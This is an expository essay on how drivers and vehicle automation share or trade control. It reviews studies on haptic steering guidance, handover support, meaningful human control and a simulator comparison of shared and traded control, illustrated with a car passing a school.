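De Winter replies that such a failure at such a moment is rare, and that sharing achieves little the rest of the time. In one study on a narrow road, haptic guidance reduced drivers' average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. They also drove faster with it, at 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7. If all traffic sped up by that proportion, Nilsson's power model would predict about a third more fatal crashes, and driving about a centimetre closer to the lane centre could hardly offset that. The same study found that gradually weakening the guidance above a certain speed remedied the increase in speed.

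The figures for the haptic pedal are no better. De Winter lists a study by Mulder and colleagues among those that found modest improvements, but in the numbers he gives, the time gap to the car ahead varied slightly more with the pedal than without it. Car-following was also slightly worse with the pedal in another study he cites.

De Winter's best argument concerns emergencies. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the car had to steer around a pedestrian. De Winter uses their results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 such emergencies if the automation worked in 99% of them and steered into oncoming traffic in the rest. He expects 10 collisions with full automation, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. He calculates that full automation would cause fewer collisions than sharing even if it steered wrongly in a quarter of the emergencies. Sharing does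 worse because the driver has to steer correctly even when the automation is right. But unlike ordinary driver assistance, the fully automated version disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not spoil a good manoeuvre or correct a bad one.

Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison because they act when no human could react in time and nobody relies on them for normal driving. De Winter calls this a "no true Scotsman" fallacy, meaning that Abbink protects his claim by ruling out the counterexample. Abbink's argument is stronger for everyday driving, but the experiment shows that keeping a person involved can lead to deaths when the machine is much more reliable.

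Where drivers can intervene, the disagreement over whether they should supervise or share control depends largely on how often the automation is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that when the automation makes a dangerous error, 90% of supervising drivers crash, compared with 20% of drivers who share control. When it is right, supervising drivers never crash, but drivers who share control spoil the manoeuvre 2% of the time. Sharing control is then safer if the automation is wrong in more than about 3% of dangerous situations. Nobody has measured these percentages for cars on the road.

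Petermeijer proposes choosing between trading and sharing control based on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the system can give. Trading control suits a motorway where the car can alert the driver early to take over or stop safely by itself. Sharing control suits moderately complex roads, where errors are harder to predict and the driver has to correct them at once. In the most complex traffic, he expects the driver would have to steer alone.

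A test-track study compared traded and shared control using the same steering software. The car's planned path took it close past a parked car. With traded control, drivers took over and then had to steer without help. With shared control, they corrected the path and kept the guidance, but felt the wheel pushing against them. They preferred shared control, which is encouraging for its use on streets lined with parked vans.

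The full scheme is still a hypothesis, and de Winter and colleagues drew its curves without data. Waymo's robotaxis now drive through complicated city traffic without a driver, so complexity does not rule out automation if the system is good enough. But Mercedes has since paused the system that de Winter cited as a sign of progress for private cars. Abbink's argument is still strong for a car whose driver remains responsible on city streets.

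Production cars nevertheless mostly trade control between driver and system instead of sharing it. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed until the driver brakes, and many steering systems switch off when she turns the wheel. Shared steering is on the market as lane-keeping assistance, but drivers surveyed by Kidd and colleagues trusted it less than adaptive cruise control, partly because they found it uncomfortable. Lane changes are also difficult to share, because the driver and the system may push the wheel in opposite directions. The main reason for trading control is probably that people buy automation to have less to do, and shared control requires them to keep driving.

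### Haptic support during a handover

A car that trades control with the driver can still share it for a few seconds during the transfer. Maggi (2022) tested this in *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* with 16 drivers on a simulated motorway. The car drove itself for five minutes while they searched for arrows on a laptop. Then either the car asked them to take over, or they took over on their own initiative after completing 280 searches. They took back only the steering, because adaptive cruise control kept controlling the speed.

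For 2, 7 or 15 seconds after the handover, drivers had strong lane-keeping support, weaker support that discouraged them from leaving the lane, or none. With strong support, drivers who had started the handover themselves put 46% more effort into steering than drivers whom the car had asked to take over. Without strong support, the difference almost disappeared. This suggests that the drivers who chose to take over wanted to steer and worked against the support, whereas the others let it steer.

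After this phase, the drivers had to change lanes, sometimes with another car in their blind spot. They crashed half as often after 15 seconds of the transition as after 2. The single screen made the other car hard to see, so the absolute crash rates mean little. But the improvement suggests that drivers who can already hold a lane may not yet be ready for a more demanding manoeuvre.

Maggi concludes from this and later experiments that strong support helps most in the first five seconds after the car asks the driver to take over. Drivers could cope with lane changes only after about ten seconds, whether they or the car had started the handover. He advises against supporting drivers who take over by choice, because the guidance may counteract what they are trying to do.

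That advice seems sensible on the school street, where a driver who grabs the wheel has probably seen something. But the experiment did not test this, because its drivers took over when they reached a target number of arrows. They also judged the arrangement poorly, rating their share of authority over the steering about the same whatever support they had, at an average of 5.1 on a scale of 1 to 7.

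### Meaningful human control

A driver may be holding the wheel and still lack the kind of control that makes it fair to hold her responsible. Philosophers and engineers call this kind of control "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. It is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, which Veluwenkamp (2022) describes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

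In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that control requires more than a human presence. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but may have too little information to control it. Someone with more influence may still lack the mental capacity to respond in time, or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

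They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) adds that this person must understand the system's real capabilities and willingly accept moral responsibility for what it does.

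Three cars pass the school at 3:20. The first has driver assistance that holds 30 km/h but has no access to the school's timetable. It responds to the speed limit but not to the bell that is about to ring, so the driver has to slow down for the bell herself. If she wrongly believes that the car slows near schools by itself, neither she nor the car will slow down. She would probably still be legally at fault, but she would not meet Heikoop and colleagues' requirement because she misunderstood the system.

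The second car has a stored timetable and slows to 22 km/h, so it satisfies the tracking condition here even if nobody on board is thinking about the school. The manufacturer can identify the engineers who chose the speed and the manager who approved it, so tracing is possible too. Meaningful human control therefore does not require a human to act at the time.

The third car also slows to 22, because its model learned this from recorded drivers. It responds correctly on this street, but perhaps nobody can predict whether it would slow for a school in another town. The manufacturer may accept liability for the car without understanding it well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

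Tracking also does not settle whose reasons count for more. The driver may be late, the people behind may want to drive at 40, and parents on the pavement may want everyone to slow down. Somebody still has to rank these reasons, as the experts' disagreement about overtaking a cyclist showed.

Understanding the system also demands a lot of the driver. Heikoop and colleagues used driving-test standards, traffic rules and advanced courses to count the skills, rules and behaviours a newly qualified European driver needs. Driver assistance that both steers and controls speed reduces the skills from 128 to 114 and the rules from 254 to 250. But it raises the behaviours for unfamiliar situations from 65 to 81, because the driver must also understand how she and the system divide the work. The counts treat checking the oil and merging into traffic as equal items, so they don't measure how much harder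 or easier driving becomes.

At Level 3, the driver needs far fewer skills while the system drives, but she needs all of her driving skills again when she takes over. *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Heikoop and Hagenzieker, 2018) says the expectation that she can then perform as if she had been driving manually "appears to be misplaced".

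### Measuring control in a simulator

Researchers have only recently begun to measure these ideas while people drive. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way country road and overtook slower traffic. On every automated drive, it also steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him, and the driver had to steer away.

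Each participant drove four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. Under traded control, a driver who applied more than 0.2 N m of torque had full authority over the steering. If the torque stayed below that level for more than a second, the automation gradually took over again.

The researchers based their questions on four properties that earlier work had derived from tracking and tracing. The system should operate only where doing so is morally acceptable, human and machine should have compatible representations of the situation, the human should have enough ability and authority to control the outcome, and someone should know that he or she is responsible. The researchers did not test the first property because it was the same in both versions. For the others, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10.

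With shared control, drivers reacted faster to the failure, used lower peak force and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. They also seemed to feel more in control and to understand the car better, although the researchers treat these ratings as exploratory. Responsibility ratings were fairly high in both versions.

Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers detected the driver's response from opposing torques in one version and from the change of authority in the other. The traded version also gave no warnings or takeover requests, which made it a weak baseline. Abbink co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent test of his side of the debate.

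The search for objective signs of meaningful human control was less successful. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings, but the data confirmed only one. The more drivers and the motor pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. The car had no actual understanding of drivers, because it followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance.

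Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later reported more control, perhaps because a late correction is larger and feels more like steering. Adjusting a car until drivers feel in control might therefore make it less safe. The ratings of responsibility raise a similar concern, since drivers accepted responsibility after the researchers told them to intervene, even though they could not brake or change the car's speed.

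### Where a driver's judgement can enter

Besides sharing control or taking over, a driver can contribute her judgement by choosing settings before a trip or making brief choices during it. De Winter and colleagues mention manoeuvre-based control, in which the driver might tell the car to overtake and leave the steering to the system.

| Entry point | Contexts it suits | What it demands of the driver | How it fails |
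| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settings before the trip | Lasting preferences and facts known in advance | Foresight, and knowledge of what each setting does | The setting applies on a street she did not have in mind |
| Brief choices during the trip | Decisions that can wait, such as whether to pass a slow cyclist | A proper look at the scene before answering | She agrees out of habit or answers too late |
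| Continuous haptic input | Streets where the system often needs small corrections | Hands on the wheel or a foot on the pedal, and constant attention | The two push against each other, or she follows bad guidance |
| Takeover | A limit the system can foresee, such as a motorway exit | Time to rebuild her picture of the traffic | She takes over too late, or before she understands the scene |

Settings are the easiest way for a driver to share control with the vehicle, but they respond least to the current situation. A driver may choose a 10% speed margin on the motorway without thinking about schools, and the margin will still apply when she drives past one. She may assume that the software will allow for the children, while its designers assumed that she would. A setting such as "slow down near schools at closing time" avoids this problem if the car has the school's timetable.

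Offering the driver a brief choice works well when the car can wait safely for the answer. Behind a cyclist at 20 km/h, she has time to check the road and decide whether to pass. At 40 km/h past the parked vans, the car covers 33 metres in the three seconds she might need to read a question. She also has to know what her answer will do. If she confirms that the road ahead is clear, she may think she is only describing it, while the car treats her answer as permission to overtake. The remote assistant's "No" in Austin had a similar effect.

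Haptic input should make it clearer what the driver and the vehicle are each doing, but de Winter points out that the driver feels almost nothing when she already agrees with the guidance. She then cannot tell by touch whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist needs status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings for this reason, which add to her workload. Petermeijer adds that a driver could keep her hands on the wheel without paying attention.

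The worst confusion in a takeover occurs when nobody is driving, as when the Tesla driver's hands hovered over the wheel after Autopilot had switched off. The driver and the automation can also both try to steer at once. In the traded version that George and colleagues tested, a driver who swerved around a motorcyclist and then relaxed her grip would soon return the steering to the automation without pressing anything. If she did not notice, her next small correction might feel like a fault in the car.

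On the school street, a car could combine several of these. It could slow to 22 km/h by default before the bell, let the driver go faster by pressing through a stiffer pedal if she knows better, and keep emergency braking ready throughout. De Winter and colleagues caution that combining shared and traded functions needs more research, especially on how the car should choose between the driver's action and its own. A child stepping out while the driver is pressing hard on the pedal would be a good test, because the car would have to brake despite her input and she would have to understand immediately why.
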